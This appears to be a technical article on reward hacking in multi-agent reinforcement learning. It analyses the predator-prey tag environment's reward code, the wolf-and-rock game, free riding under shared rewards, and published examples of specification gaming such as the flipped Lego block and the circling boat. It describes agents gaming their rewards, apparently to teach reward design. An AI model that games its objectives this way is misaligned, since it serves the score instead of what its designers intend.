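# Reward hacking and unintended strategies in mixed cooperative-competitive multi-agent learning

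## Rewards, games and what counts as an exploit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase a numerical score. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several such programs in a shared environment, where they may cooperate, compete, or do both at once. The designer writes a scoring rule to represent the intended behaviour, but the learners receive only the score. Reward hacking happens when they raise the score through behaviour that serves the designer's purpose less well. Having several learners makes reward hacking harder to prevent and to recognise.

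### Agents, returns and games

An agent is anything in the world that chooses actions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, a function from what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. After each step the environment issues a reward, a single number, and the sum of these numbers over an episode (one run of the game from start to finish) is the agent's return. Later rewards usually count for less. In the notation of Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, lightly simplified, the return of agent i is

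Rᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)

where rᵢ(t) is its reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1. Training pushes each policy towards a higher expected return.

Many rewards are feature-based, meaning that they are weighted sums of features. A feature is a measured quantity of the state or of an event, such as a distance, a collision or a capture. For instance, a feature-based reward might be one that adds 5 for each capture and subtracts 1 for each collision.

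The standard model of several agents in one world is the Markov game, also called the stochastic game, which is the name used in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. At every step, the agents all choose at the same time, the world moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. In many versions, an agent sees only part of the state and has to act on a private observation.

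The type of game depends on how the agents' reward functions relate to one another. If all agents receive the same reward, the game is cooperative. If the rewards always sum to zero, so that one side's gain is the other's loss, it is competitive. All other games are mixed, including a match between two teams, where teammates share interests but the teams' interests conflict. Albrecht and colleagues describe a foraging task in which changing only the rewards changes the type of game. Agents move around a grid and collect items, some of which need two agents to lift. If every agent receives a point whenever any agent collects an item, the game is cooperative. If only the agents that took part in the lifting are rewarded, the game is mixed, because agents still need each other for the heavy items but compete for the light ones. These labels describe the rewards as written, so a designer who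 wants cooperation can create a mixed game without noticing.

For a lone agent, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. When there are several agents, the best policy for one depends on the policies of the others, and the policy that earns it the most against them is called its best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, though the outcome need not be good for anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choose each move a third of the time. One can test whether a set of policies is an equilibrium by holding the other policies fixed for each agent in turn, finding that agent's best policy, and checking whether it earns more than the current one.

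### Exploits and their look-alikes

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing a block is difficult, and the arm instead learned to flip the red block over, which also raised the bottom face.

The arm's score rose under the written reward, but the arm made no progress on the intended objective. A behaviour is an exploit if it scores higher than the intended behaviour under the reward as written but does worse on the intended objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea by defining a written ("proxy") reward and a true reward as a hackable pair if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

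Definitions of reward hacking differ in what they compare the behaviour with. Skalse and colleagues allow a comparison between any two policies, which suits a theory of when a reward is safe but is far too strict for classifying what actual agents do. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which concerns language models trained on several rewards at once, considers only policies that are optimal for the combined reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a baseline policy, such as typical human driving, and counts a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below the baseline's. By that standard, an agent that exploits its reward but still beats the baseline is not reward hacking. In a game with a known purpose, the intended behaviour is easier to compare against, since a programmer can often script it, run it, and add up the reward it would have received.

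| Scores higher than the intended behaviour under the written reward? | Worse on the intended objective? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reward hacking or environment exploit |
| No | Yes | Learning trap |
| Yes | No | Surprising but legitimate strategy |

The first row still combines two kinds of case. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from researchers, divides exploits by where the fault lies. Sometimes the reward signal is flawed. In NetHack, an old dungeon game, the player's aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for doing it learns nothing, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold. At a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed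 monsters there for as long as they could. They broke no rule of the game, but their scores were a poor measure of progress.

In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the environment is under-constrained because it contains a bug or lacks a limit that the designer took for granted. Dharna and colleagues recount how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing, and even put out fireballs as they formed. This trick relied on a flaw in the imitation and doesn't exist in the real game.

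Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" for exploits of both flawed rewards and under-constrained environments. I call the second kind an environment exploit because the two need different repairs. A flawed reward generally calls for a change in what earns the agent points, whereas an under-constrained environment calls for a bug fix or a rule that nobody had thought to enforce. The boundary is still fuzzy. The well-known boat-racing agent circled for points instead of finishing the race because it scored for each target it hit and the targets in the lagoon kept reappearing. Changing either the scoring or the lagoon could have stopped it. Krakovna and colleagues go further and count the choice of environment as part of the task specification. On their account, a simulator bug matters because it breaks an assumption the designer didn't notice making, and designers make such assumptions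 about the real world too.

In a learning trap, the agent does the wrong thing even though the written reward is higher for the right thing, because training stopped short of finding it. From the outside, this looks like an exploit. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not the best available. They cite Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated runner, for which a later method found a cartwheeling gait that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The absence of an exploit may likewise only mean that the learner was too weak to find one, so replacing a weak algorithm with a strong one can fix a trap and also uncover a hack.

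A surprising strategy is not necessarily an exploit. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line in a pattern that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. Some onlookers assumed that the operator had made a mistake. The move helped to win the game, which is what the designers wanted, so the answer to the second question is no. Krakovna and colleagues place this move and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to separate the two kinds. They are hard to separate because the second question refers to an intention, and designers seldom write their intentions out in full. The judgement also depends on purpose, since the flipped block is a good result for somebody who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a score.

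### What several learners add

When a single agent learns in a fixed environment, the best policy stays the same. When two agents learn together, each is part of the other's environment, so the same action in the same state can lead to a different result as the other agent's policy changes. Lowe and colleagues point out that this violates the assumptions on which the convergence of standard methods rests. The best response also changes. Paper is the best answer to an opponent who favours rock, but not after that opponent switches to scissors. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that, for the same reason, a reward function that produces cooperation at iteration 1,000 of training may induce defection at iteration 2,000. An exploit can therefore appear late in training or disappear once another agent learns to counter it, and a check against one set of opponents is weak evidence about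 another.

The effects of an exploit also depend on whether another learner loses by it. In a competitive game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so the losing side has a reason to find a counter. Sometimes this stops the exploit, and sometimes it produces a new one. The exploit can also spoil the losing side's training, which is spent learning to cope with a trick instead of learning the game. When a cooperative team finds a loophole in its shared reward, no other learner loses by it, so none has a reason to counter it.

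Some failures arise only from several agents' combined actions. Manheim (2018) models one in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Several agents raise the same measured quantity, which tracks their real goal up to a threshold and works against it beyond that. Suppose the threshold is 10 and each agent raises the quantity by 4. One or two agents do no harm, but three bring the total to 12. Each then damages its own goal through an action that would be harmless alone, so inspecting any single policy would reveal nothing wrong.

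Learning traps also become more likely. Lowe and colleagues analyse a game in which N agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward only if all choices match. If the agents start by choosing at random with equal odds, the chance that a single trial moves their policies in a helpful direction is proportional to (1/2)^N. With ten agents, that factor is about one in a thousand. Each agent's reward depends on so many other agents' choices that the effect of its own choice is hard to detect.

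*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats reward design as a form of mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested players. The behaviour that a reward induces is an optimum when there is one agent but an equilibrium when there are several, so the designer of a multi-agent system has to ask what behaviour the agents will settle into as they respond to one another.

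### A reward with the wrong equilibrium

In an invented example, two robots carry crates through a single doorway, and the designer wants them to move as many crates as possible in total. The reward gives each robot one point for every crate it delivers itself. Each robot can take turns at the door or push in. The table lists robot A's points first and robot B's second.

| | B takes turns | B pushes in |
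|---|---|---|
| **A takes turns** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A pushes in** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes turns, A earns 4 by pushing in and 3 by taking turns. If B pushes in, A earns 1 by pushing in and nothing by taking turns. Pushing in is better either way, and the same holds for B, so in the only equilibrium both robots jam in the doorway and deliver 2 crates between them, compared with 6 in the intended outcome. Each robot is playing as well as it can against the other, yet their combined total is the worst in the table. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of conflict between individual and joint interest.

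With the same crates, rewarding each robot for the pair's total would remove the problem. If B takes turns, A gets 6 by taking turns and 4 by pushing in. If B pushes in, A gets 4 by taking turns and 2 by pushing in. Taking turns is now the better choice in both cases, but each robot is also rewarded for the other's work.

As they stand, the two questions would wrongly class the jam as a learning trap. Each robot earns 1 point in the jam, fewer than the 3 it would earn if both took turns, so the answer to the first question seems to be no. But better learning would not get the robots out, and poor learning might even help. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes in which idealised learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma can fail to settle and, as a result, average a higher reward than they would at equilibrium.

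The Stag Hunt is a real trap. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. Both receive 4 if both hunt stag, and 2 if both hunt hare; if they split, the hare hunter receives 3 and the stag hunter nothing. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But if one hunter chooses stag with probability p, the other expects 4p from stag and 2 + p from hare, so stag is the better choice only when p exceeds two thirds. Early in training, when agents act roughly at random, p is near one half and hare looks better (2.5 against 2). Each hunter starts to choose hare more often, which makes stag still less attractive to the other, and the pair can settle on hunting hare for 2 points each.

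In both games, the agents end up earning less than they could have. The games differ in what happens when one agent departs from the intended behaviour while the others keep to it. A robot that starts pushing in raises its own reward from 3 points to 4 but cuts the total from 6 crates to 4. The reward favours this departure, so pushing in is reward hacking. A hunter that leaves the stag drops from 4 points to 3, so the reward already supports the intended outcome, and the failure comes from how the agents learned. When a whole team shares one reward, its members gain and lose together, so the comparison is between the team's joint behaviour and the joint behaviour the designer intended.

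## The tag game: payment for every touch and a fine for leaving the arena

The tag game is a real training environment, unlike the invented example of the two robots at the doorway, whose reward was chosen to make the fault easy to find. The tag game's reward is still short enough to check by hand. Lowe and colleagues introduced the game in 2017 as "predator-prey", one of the particle environments, a widely used set of simple two-dimensional multi-agent games. Three slow predators chase one faster prey around a square arena with a few large round obstacles. When a predator touches the prey, the predators receive a reward and the prey receives a penalty.

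The paper does not give the sizes of the rewards and penalties, but they are in the accompanying code, OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (2018). OpenAI has since archived that code, and the Farama Foundation, a non-profit for reinforcement-learning software, maintains a successor. The reward in Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag* is the same as in the original. The paper uses "adversary" for the prey, whereas the code uses "adversaries" for the predators and "good agent" for the prey.

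### What a touch pays

Every agent is a disc with a radius of 0.075 for predators and 0.05 for the prey. A predator touches the prey when their centres are less than 0.125 apart. At every step, the prey loses 10 for each predator touching it, and each predator gains 10 for every touch by any predator. A predator that idles on the far side of the arena therefore earns as much as the one that made contact, which allows free riding.

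| Predators touching the prey | Prey's reward | Each predator's reward | Sum over all four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | +10 | +20 |
| 2 | −20 | +20 | +40 |
| 3 | −30 | +30 | +60 |

The game is not zero-sum, because the three predators together gain three times what the prey loses from a touch. Each predator gains as much as the prey loses, so the conflict between the prey and any one predator is as sharp as in a zero-sum game. The overview page for the whole set, Farama Foundation's *MPE*, warns that its adversarial games are not always perfectly zero-sum.

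The total reward over the four agents rises by 20 with every touch. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) plotted this total for tag in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*. Their versions of two learning algorithms reached higher totals than the original code, which they attributed mainly to more random exploration at the start of training. They also cautioned that in adversarial games a higher total does not necessarily mean better agents. In tag, a higher total means more touches or smaller fines, and the training curve can't show whether the predators improved or the prey got worse.

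When a predator catches a prey, nothing happens to the prey, the episode continues, and the code checks for touches again at the next step. The rules allow a predator to keep contact, and doing so for ten steps earns 100 for itself and for each of its teammates, the same as ten separate captures. If all three predators keep contact for those ten steps, each earns 300. The simulated physics pushes overlapping bodies apart, so the predators have to keep pressing on the prey, which should be easiest when they pin it against an obstacle or press from several sides at once.

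Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. If the goal is to pin the prey down, the reward measures it well. If the goal is to catch the prey reliably, the less reliable of two teams can earn more. Suppose one team touches the prey in every episode but loses it after a single step, which earns each predator 10 per episode. Another team misses the prey in half its episodes, but in the other half one of its predators stays in contact for ten steps, which earns each predator 50 per episode on average. The second team earns five times as much despite catching the prey half as often. With several prey, a team also earns the same for holding one of them for ten steps as for catching ten of them once each.

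### What the 2017 touch counts measured

Lowe and colleagues used tag to compare two learning methods. Both train a critic, a network that estimates an agent's future return. In the older method, DDPG, the critic receives only the agent's own observations and actions. In MADDPG, which the paper introduced, the critic receives every agent's observations and actions, but only during training. The team trained predators and prey with each method and then played them against each other, once with prey 30% faster than the predators and once with prey twice as fast. The game had three obstacles, one more than in the released code.

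| Touches per episode against | DDPG predators | MADDPG predators |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG prey, 30% faster | 9.4 | 16.1 |
| MADDPG prey, 30% faster | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| DDPG prey, twice as fast | 0.321 | 0.405 |
| MADDPG prey, twice as fast | 0.298 | 0.202 |

The MADDPG paper emphasizes that MADDPG predators did far better against DDPG prey (16.1 touches) than DDPG predators did against MADDPG prey (10.3). The rest of the table is less clear-cut. DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey slightly more often than DDPG prey (10.3 against 9.4), so by this measure MADDPG did not produce better prey against them. The averages come from three training runs per method, and touches are so rare against the fastest prey that the differences are hard to interpret.

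The larger difficulty is that the score counts touches, which are also what the predators are rewarded for. The evaluation counter in the released code adds one for each predator in contact with the prey at each step. A score of 16 could therefore mean sixteen separate catches, one catch that a single predator held for sixteen steps, or a little over five steps with all three predators touching the prey. An episode lasts 25 steps by default. Sixteen separate catches of a faster prey seem unlikely in that time, so much of the count was probably prolonged or simultaneous contact, but the proportion can't be determined from an average. A team that had learned to maximize contact would have scored higher even if it made no more separate catches.

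Contact farming in tag is thus an inference from the reward rule, and Lowe and colleagues do not report that their predators did it. One could easily test for it by logging when each contact begins and ends, how long the first catch takes, and in how many episodes the prey escapes entirely. If a change in training raised the touch count without shortening the time to the first catch or reducing the number of escapes, the extra touches would be farming.

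The current version of tag is in the MPE2 package, whose version 1.1.0 came out in May 2026, according to Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026). Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, the game's manual page, describes a newer option, off by default, that ends the episode as soon as every prey is in contact with at least one predator. The standard game has a single prey, so with this option on, the first touch ends the episode and predators get no reward for holding contact.

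The option also creates new incentives. If three predators reach the prey in the same step, each receives 30, but if one gets there first, each receives only 10 and the game ends. The predators therefore have a reason to hang back and arrive together. With two prey, farming becomes possible again because the episode ends only when both are caught at the same moment. The predators can hold one prey, leave the other alone, and collect reward for every remaining step. Catching the second prey would add at most 30 to each predator's reward for that step and stop all further reward. These are again deductions from the rule, but they show why a change to when an episode ends needs the same checking as a change to the reward.

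### The price of leaving

The arena has no walls. According to a comment in the original code, agents "are allowed to go beyond the viewing screen". In the maintained version, the display window grows to keep them in view.

A prey that is faster than its predators can escape them indefinitely on an open plane. The code gives the prey a top speed of 1.3 and the predators 1.0, and each step lasts 0.1 units of time, so at full speed the prey covers 0.13 units per step and a predator 0.10. Once the prey is clear of the pack and running in a straight line, its lead grows by 0.03 units per step. Inside the arena, which is 2 units wide, it would reach the far side in about 15 steps and have to turn, and the predators could take a shorter path to intercept it.

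Farama Foundation's documentation gives the purpose of the fine in half a sentence: "So that good agents don't run to infinity". Writing x for the prey's distance from the centre line along one axis, the fine at each step is

- 0 if x is below 0.9
- 10(x − 0.9) if x is between 0.9 and 1.0
- e^(2x − 2), but never more than 10, if x is 1.0 or more.

The code calculates the penalty for leaving the arena separately for the horizontal and vertical axes and adds the two results. Only the prey receives this penalty, so the predators can follow the prey out without losing reward for it.

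| Prey's distance from the centre line, one axis | Fine per step | Equivalent in touches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.74 |
| 2.15 and beyond | 10.00 | 1.00 |

The fine for each axis reaches its cap of 10 where e^(2x − 2) = 10, at x = 1 + ln(10)/2, or about 2.15. Moving farther out along that axis doesn't increase it. Prey that runs straight out through one side therefore loses at most 10 per step, the same as for a single touch. If it leaves through a corner, the fines for both axes are added, so it can lose up to 20. Even this maximum is less than the 30 per step it loses when three predators are touching it.

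The prey does better by leaving the arena whenever the fine is smaller than the penalty for the touches it avoids. To break even, it must avoid one touch every ten steps at x = 1.0 and slightly more than one every four steps at x = 1.5. Far outside the arena, it must avoid one touch per step, which is as many as a single predator in constant contact would inflict.

Suppose that the prey is at 0.9, already at top speed, and runs straight out with the pack behind it. Its fines over the first five steps total 9.5, slightly less than the penalty for one touch. Over ten steps they total about 44, which is more than the penalty for four touches but less than the penalty for two steps in contact with three predators. Discounting during training shrinks the total for a long run further, because the fines grow with distance and the largest come last. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Lowe and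 colleagues used, the ten-step total falls from 44 to about 32.

A prey that runs away for a whole episode loses roughly as much reward as one that stays and plays. Under the physics of the original code, a prey that starts from rest at the centre and runs in a straight line for all 25 steps ends up about 3 units away and is fined about 108. When both sides had trained with MADDPG, predators touched the prey 11.0 times per episode on average, which reduced its reward by 110. The close match is a coincidence, and the comparison is rough because it assumes that no predator or obstacle is in the way and leaves out discounting and any fines the trained prey also received. A prey that left only when the predators were about to corner it would be fined much less.

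The fine discourages the prey from leaving but doesn't prevent it, as a wall would. According to a comment in the code, the fine is there "so that they can be caught by the adversaries". A prey that takes the fine and stays out of reach defeats that purpose, and it earns more than one that stays inside and gets caught. Like contact farming, this strategy is derived from the reward rule, not taken from a report of trained agents. The prey probably can't save its escape for the last five steps, when leaving would lose it little reward, because it observes only positions and velocities and can't tell how many steps remain.

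A higher fine is an obvious fix, but it is harder to set than it looks. A fine above 30 at the boundary would make any single step outside worse than any single step inside, though a short excursion could still increase the agent's total reward if it kept the pursuers away for long enough afterwards.

The original code contains traces of other attempts to keep prey inside the arena. In a more elaborate version of tag, with four predators, two prey, food and forests to hide in, OpenAI left a disabled function that builds solid blocks around the arena, with a note that a negative reward now replaces them. A flat fine of 10 for being outside is also disabled. The version in use doubles the sliding fine and halves the penalty for a touch to 5, so leaving is penalized four times as heavily relative to being caught. Far out on one axis, the prey loses 20 per step, as much as if all four predators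 touched it at once. At 1.5, it loses 5.4, still only about as much as for one touch.

The same file also has a simpler fault. According to the project's description, the prey earn a reward for being near food. In the code, a prey gains 2 for every step in which it touches food, but it also gains 0.05 times its distance from the nearest food, which rewards moving away. This second term is only 0.1 at a distance of 2 and probably has little effect. With a larger weight, the same sign error would have driven the prey away from food.

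### A distance bonus with no upper limit

Agents rarely touch while they still move at random, so they have little to learn from early in training. To help with this, the tag code includes an optional shaping reward, which rewards intermediate progress and is off by default. When it is on, the prey gains 0.1 times the sum of its distances from the predators at every step, and each predator loses 0.1 times the sum of all predators' distances to their nearest prey.

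The prey's distance bonus has no upper limit. Each additional unit of distance from all three predators adds 0.3 to its reward at every later step. Near the arena's edge, the fine grows faster than the bonus, by 10 per unit of distance between 0.9 and 1.0 and by at least 2 per unit just beyond 1.0. The fine stops growing at 2.15, so moving farther out from there raises the prey's reward. At about 33 units from all three predators, the bonus reaches 10 and cancels the maximum fine for one axis.

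This does no harm in a standard episode of 25 steps, because the prey travels only about 3 units in that time. But users can change the episode length. The prey would need about 260 steps to get 33 units away from the predators if they stayed put, and more than a thousand if they chased it at full speed. The same reward formula can therefore be sound at one episode length and unsound at another. Potential-based shaping rewards the change in a score rather than the score itself, so it would reward a gain in distance once instead of at every step.

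### Boundary fines in later studies

Researchers who adapted the game have had to write their own boundary rules. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) studied whether an agent can learn to help another without knowing the other's goal. They trained predators and prey in the usual way, froze their policies, and added three helpers. A helper's reward was high when the prey had many options open, measured by how evenly the prey's policy spread its probability over the possible actions. With this reward and a boundary fine of their own, the helpers learned to shield the prey from the predators.

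The original fine applies only to the prey, so the added helpers could have left the arena without penalty. Franzmeyer and colleagues fined them at the same rate as the prey, and gave faster training as the reason. The added fine is not strong evidence of an exploit, because the helpers earned nothing by being far away. A helper that drifted out of the arena would have been failing to learn its task rather than gaming its reward. The study also includes a comparison group of helpers whose only reward is the boundary fine, which shows how much protection comes merely from keeping three extra bodies near the action. Helpers with the full reward protected the prey much better.

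*FlickerFusion* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual roles. The prey are learning agents, and the predators are scripted to always head for the nearest prey. The arena runs from −2 to 2 on each axis, and an episode lasts 200 steps, eight times the usual length. The penalty for a touch is 2. The penalty for being outside the arena is 5^(x − 2), capped at 25, where x is the larger of the prey's distances from the two centre lines.

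Relative to the penalty for a touch, this fine is much larger than the original. The prey loses 5 at one unit beyond the line, equal to two and a half touches, and the maximum of 25 at two units, equal to twelve and a half. The largest group of predators tested was seven, which could take at most 14 from a prey per step, so the prey no longer gains by fleeing far outside the arena. Just over the line, however, the fine is only 1, half the penalty for a touch, so a prey with a predator close behind would still do better to step across.

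Koh and colleagues also built a game called Repel, in which agents try to get as far from their adversaries as they can without leaving a set region. Without the boundary, the task would be impossible to finish, because a reward for distance has no maximum on an open plane and the best policy is to keep running. In hide-and-seek, some trained hiders did learn to run away without limit.

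## Predators that do not hunt: the wolf that hit a rock and the free rider

The prey in tag can lose less by leaving the arena than by staying within the predators' reach. Predators faced a similar choice between two losses in a game that went viral on the Chinese web in 2021. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, a wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. The designers wanted the wolf to eat as many sheep as it could, but over 20,000 training iterations the wolves got worse at catching sheep and began running into a rock, which killed them and ended the time penalty.

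ChinAI describes the designers as researchers and names only one, Sdust. The newsletter doesn't give the length of a round or the share of rounds that ended at a rock, so the calculation here leaves the length unspecified.

### What the crash was worth

Suppose that a wolf can crash at once, for a score of −1, or chase for T seconds and catch a sheep with probability p. The chase has an expected score of

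10p − 0.1T

which is higher than −1 whenever p is greater than (T − 10)/100.

| Length of the chase | Score if it fails | Chance of a catch at which chasing equals crashing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −1 | 0 |
| 20 seconds | −2 | 0.10 |
| 30 seconds | −3 | 0.20 |
| 60 seconds | −6 | 0.50 |
| 110 seconds | −11 | 1.00 |

In a 20-second round, a wolf that catches a sheep in fewer than one chase in ten does better by hitting the rock. In a round shorter than 10 seconds, hitting the rock is never better, because the penalty for failing to catch a sheep is smaller than the penalty for crashing. The formula applies the time penalty for the full T seconds even when a chase succeeds, which is slightly too harsh. If successful chases last 10 seconds on average, the break-even chance for a 20-second round falls from 0.10 to about 0.09. If the wolf also needs a few seconds to reach the rock, the break-even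 chance falls a little further.

A skilled hunter that always makes its catch within 20 seconds scores at least 8. The written reward therefore favours hunting by a wide margin, and the wolves that ran into rocks were in a learning trap. A beginner that catches its prey in one chase out of twenty averages −1.5 by chasing and −1 by crashing, so training pushes it towards crashing. The more rounds it ends by crashing, the less it practises chasing, so its chance of a catch stays low.

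Sdust's own diagnosis agrees with this. In a video about the game, Sdust blamed the problem mainly on too few training iterations, and ChinAI reports that the wolves improved with more training and eventually learned to catch sheep. If the sheep had been so fast that even the best possible wolf caught only one in twenty, crashing would have been the best policy in a 20-second round, and it would count as reward hacking. Judging the case therefore requires knowing the length of the round and the difficulty of the chase as well as the three numbers in the reward.

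The rewards did help make crashing worthwhile, though. Without the time penalty, a failed chase would score 0, and even the worst hunter would gain nothing by hitting a rock. With the time penalty in place, a crash penalty of more than 2 would have the same effect in a 20-second round, as would applying the time penalty to a dead wolf until the round ended. Raising the reward for a sheep is less reliable. A reward of 100 cuts the break-even chance of a catch to one in a hundred, but it doesn't help a wolf that has yet to catch its first sheep.

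Many people on the social network Weibo saw their own burnout in the wolf. One compared the wolves to temporary workers who lose their youth with every second, the sheep to promotions and bonuses they will never get, and the rock to *tangping*, or "lying flat", a buzzword for opting out of overwork. This reading of the game is too pessimistic, because chasing was a poor strategy only for a wolf that hadn't yet learned to hunt.

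### Why sharing a catch invites idleness

A predator in a team can also stop hunting because its teammates hunt for it. Lions do something similar. Ritz, Ratke and colleagues, in *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite field research by Scheel and Packer in which lions often held back while others hunted easy prey such as warthogs, but joined in against zebras. A lion that holds back still eats, and saves the energy of hunting.

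The designer of a multi-agent game must decide who gets the reward for a catch. An individual reward goes only to the predator that makes the catch, while a shared reward goes to the whole team. In an invented example, three predators can hunt one prey worth 12 points, and each one that hunts loses 2 points for the effort. One hunter catches the prey 40% of the time, two hunters 70%, and three 90%. Each hunter is equally likely to make the catch.

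| Number hunting | Each hunter, equal split | Each idler, equal split | Each hunter, individual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | – | 1.6 |

With an equal split, a predator always does better by staying idle. If both teammates hunt, it gets 2.8 by idling and 1.6 by joining them. If neither hunts, it gets 0 by idling and loses 0.4 by hunting alone. In the only equilibrium, nobody hunts and everyone scores 0, although each would score 1.6 if all three hunted. As in the doorway problem, each departure from the intended behaviour raises one agent's reward and lowers the number of catches, so free riding here is reward hacking. With the individual reward, an idler gets nothing and hunting always brings a higher reward, so all three hunt.

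Predators free-ride because the prize is divided while each hunter loses points for its own effort. If every predator received the full 12 points for a catch, joining the hunt would always raise its score, by 0.4 points even for the third hunter. Sharing the effort penalties along with the prize would also work, because each extra hunter raises the team's net total, from 2.8 points with one hunter to 4.4 with two and 4.8 with three. In tag, every predator receives the full reward for a touch and movement carries no penalty, so an idle predator saves nothing and could earn more by helping.

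### An experiment on dividing the kill

In *Sharing is Not Needed*, presented at a workshop of the robotics conference ICRA in 2021, Zhao, Tang and colleagues tested what happens when effort is penalized. They adapted the tag game and trained the agents with Lowe and colleagues' method, MADDPG. The original game rewarded predators for every touch, which Zhao, Tang and colleagues called a "bite". They objected that an animal eats only after a kill, and that a bite that doesn't kill takes effort and risks injury. In their version, one bite in five killed the prey, and predators were rewarded only for a kill. Each predator also lost reward in proportion to the force it used to move.

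The main variable was a "selfish index", s, which set how the predators divided a kill. A predator's share was proportional to

(d + 1 − k)^(−s)

where d is its distance from the kill and k is the smallest distance possible between two agents. At s = 0 all shares are equal. At s = 2, a predator right next to the prey gets four times as much as one that is a unit farther away. At the highest setting, 10,000, the nearest predator takes practically everything. Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of s and also varied the number of predators, the speed of the prey and the cost of movement. Each group trained for 60,000 episodes of 75 steps, and the measure of success was kills per episode.

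Selfish groups did better throughout. Their kills rose steadily with group size, while larger groups with equal shares made no more kills than smaller ones, and sometimes made fewer. Equal sharers hardly moved once movement had even a small cost, and at a cost ratio of 0.01 they earned no reward. The most selfish groups kept hunting well at the highest cost tested. Faster prey were harder for every group to catch, but the most selfish predators did best at every speed.

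Most of this is expected from the invented example, because an equal share shrinks as the group grows, while the effort each hunter saves by idling stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues then took selfish predators that already hunted well and trained them for another 60,000 episodes. Some kept their individual rewards as a comparison, while others switched to shared rewards. Those that switched made significantly fewer kills afterwards. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that coordinated hunting with shared rewards is not a Nash equilibrium, and they suggest free riding as a possible cause.

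That explanation is convincing when predators are penalized for moving, but kills also fell in a test without a movement penalty. A predator with an equal share of the reward and no penalties can increase its own reward only by increasing the number of kills, so it would gain nothing by idling. The decline in that test more likely came from the learning process, since a predator can infer little about its own contribution from a shared reward. Retraining all the predators at once also can't show whether their policies are in equilibrium, because that requires changing one policy at a time.

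### Paying only the predators that arrive

A designer can reward teamwork without paying idlers. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, did so in testing IC3Net, a system whose agents learn when to send messages to one another. Predators with limited vision search a grid for a prey that doesn't move. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey and then stays there, earning at each step

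0.05 × n^λ

where n is the number of predators on the prey. The exponent λ is 1 in the cooperative setting, 0 in the mixed one and −1 in the competitive one. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of |λ|, which would make the mixed reward zero, but the text beside it gives 0.05.)

| Predators on the prey | Each earns, cooperative | Each earns, mixed | Each earns, competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
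| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A predator that stays away loses 0.05 per step in all three settings, so it gains nothing by free riding. Searching carries a time penalty, as in the wolf game, but here a predator cannot escape the penalty by hitting a rock.

A predator's incentive to inform its teammates depends on the setting. In the cooperative setting, it gains when others arrive, and the trained predators sent messages almost all the time. In the competitive setting, where a second arrival halves the first predator's reward, the predators communicated little, mostly while they were still searching, and stopped once they had reached the prey.

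Singh and colleagues also compared individual rewards with a reward averaged over the whole team. Their system combines individual rewards with control over messages, so its results can't isolate the effect of the rewards. Comparing two simpler controllers that couldn't communicate and differed only in the reward isolates that effect better.

| Task | Individual reward | Team average |
|---|---|---|
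| Finding the prey, largest grid (steps, fewer is better) | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Crossing a busy traffic junction, hardest version (success) | 35.0% | 47.0% |
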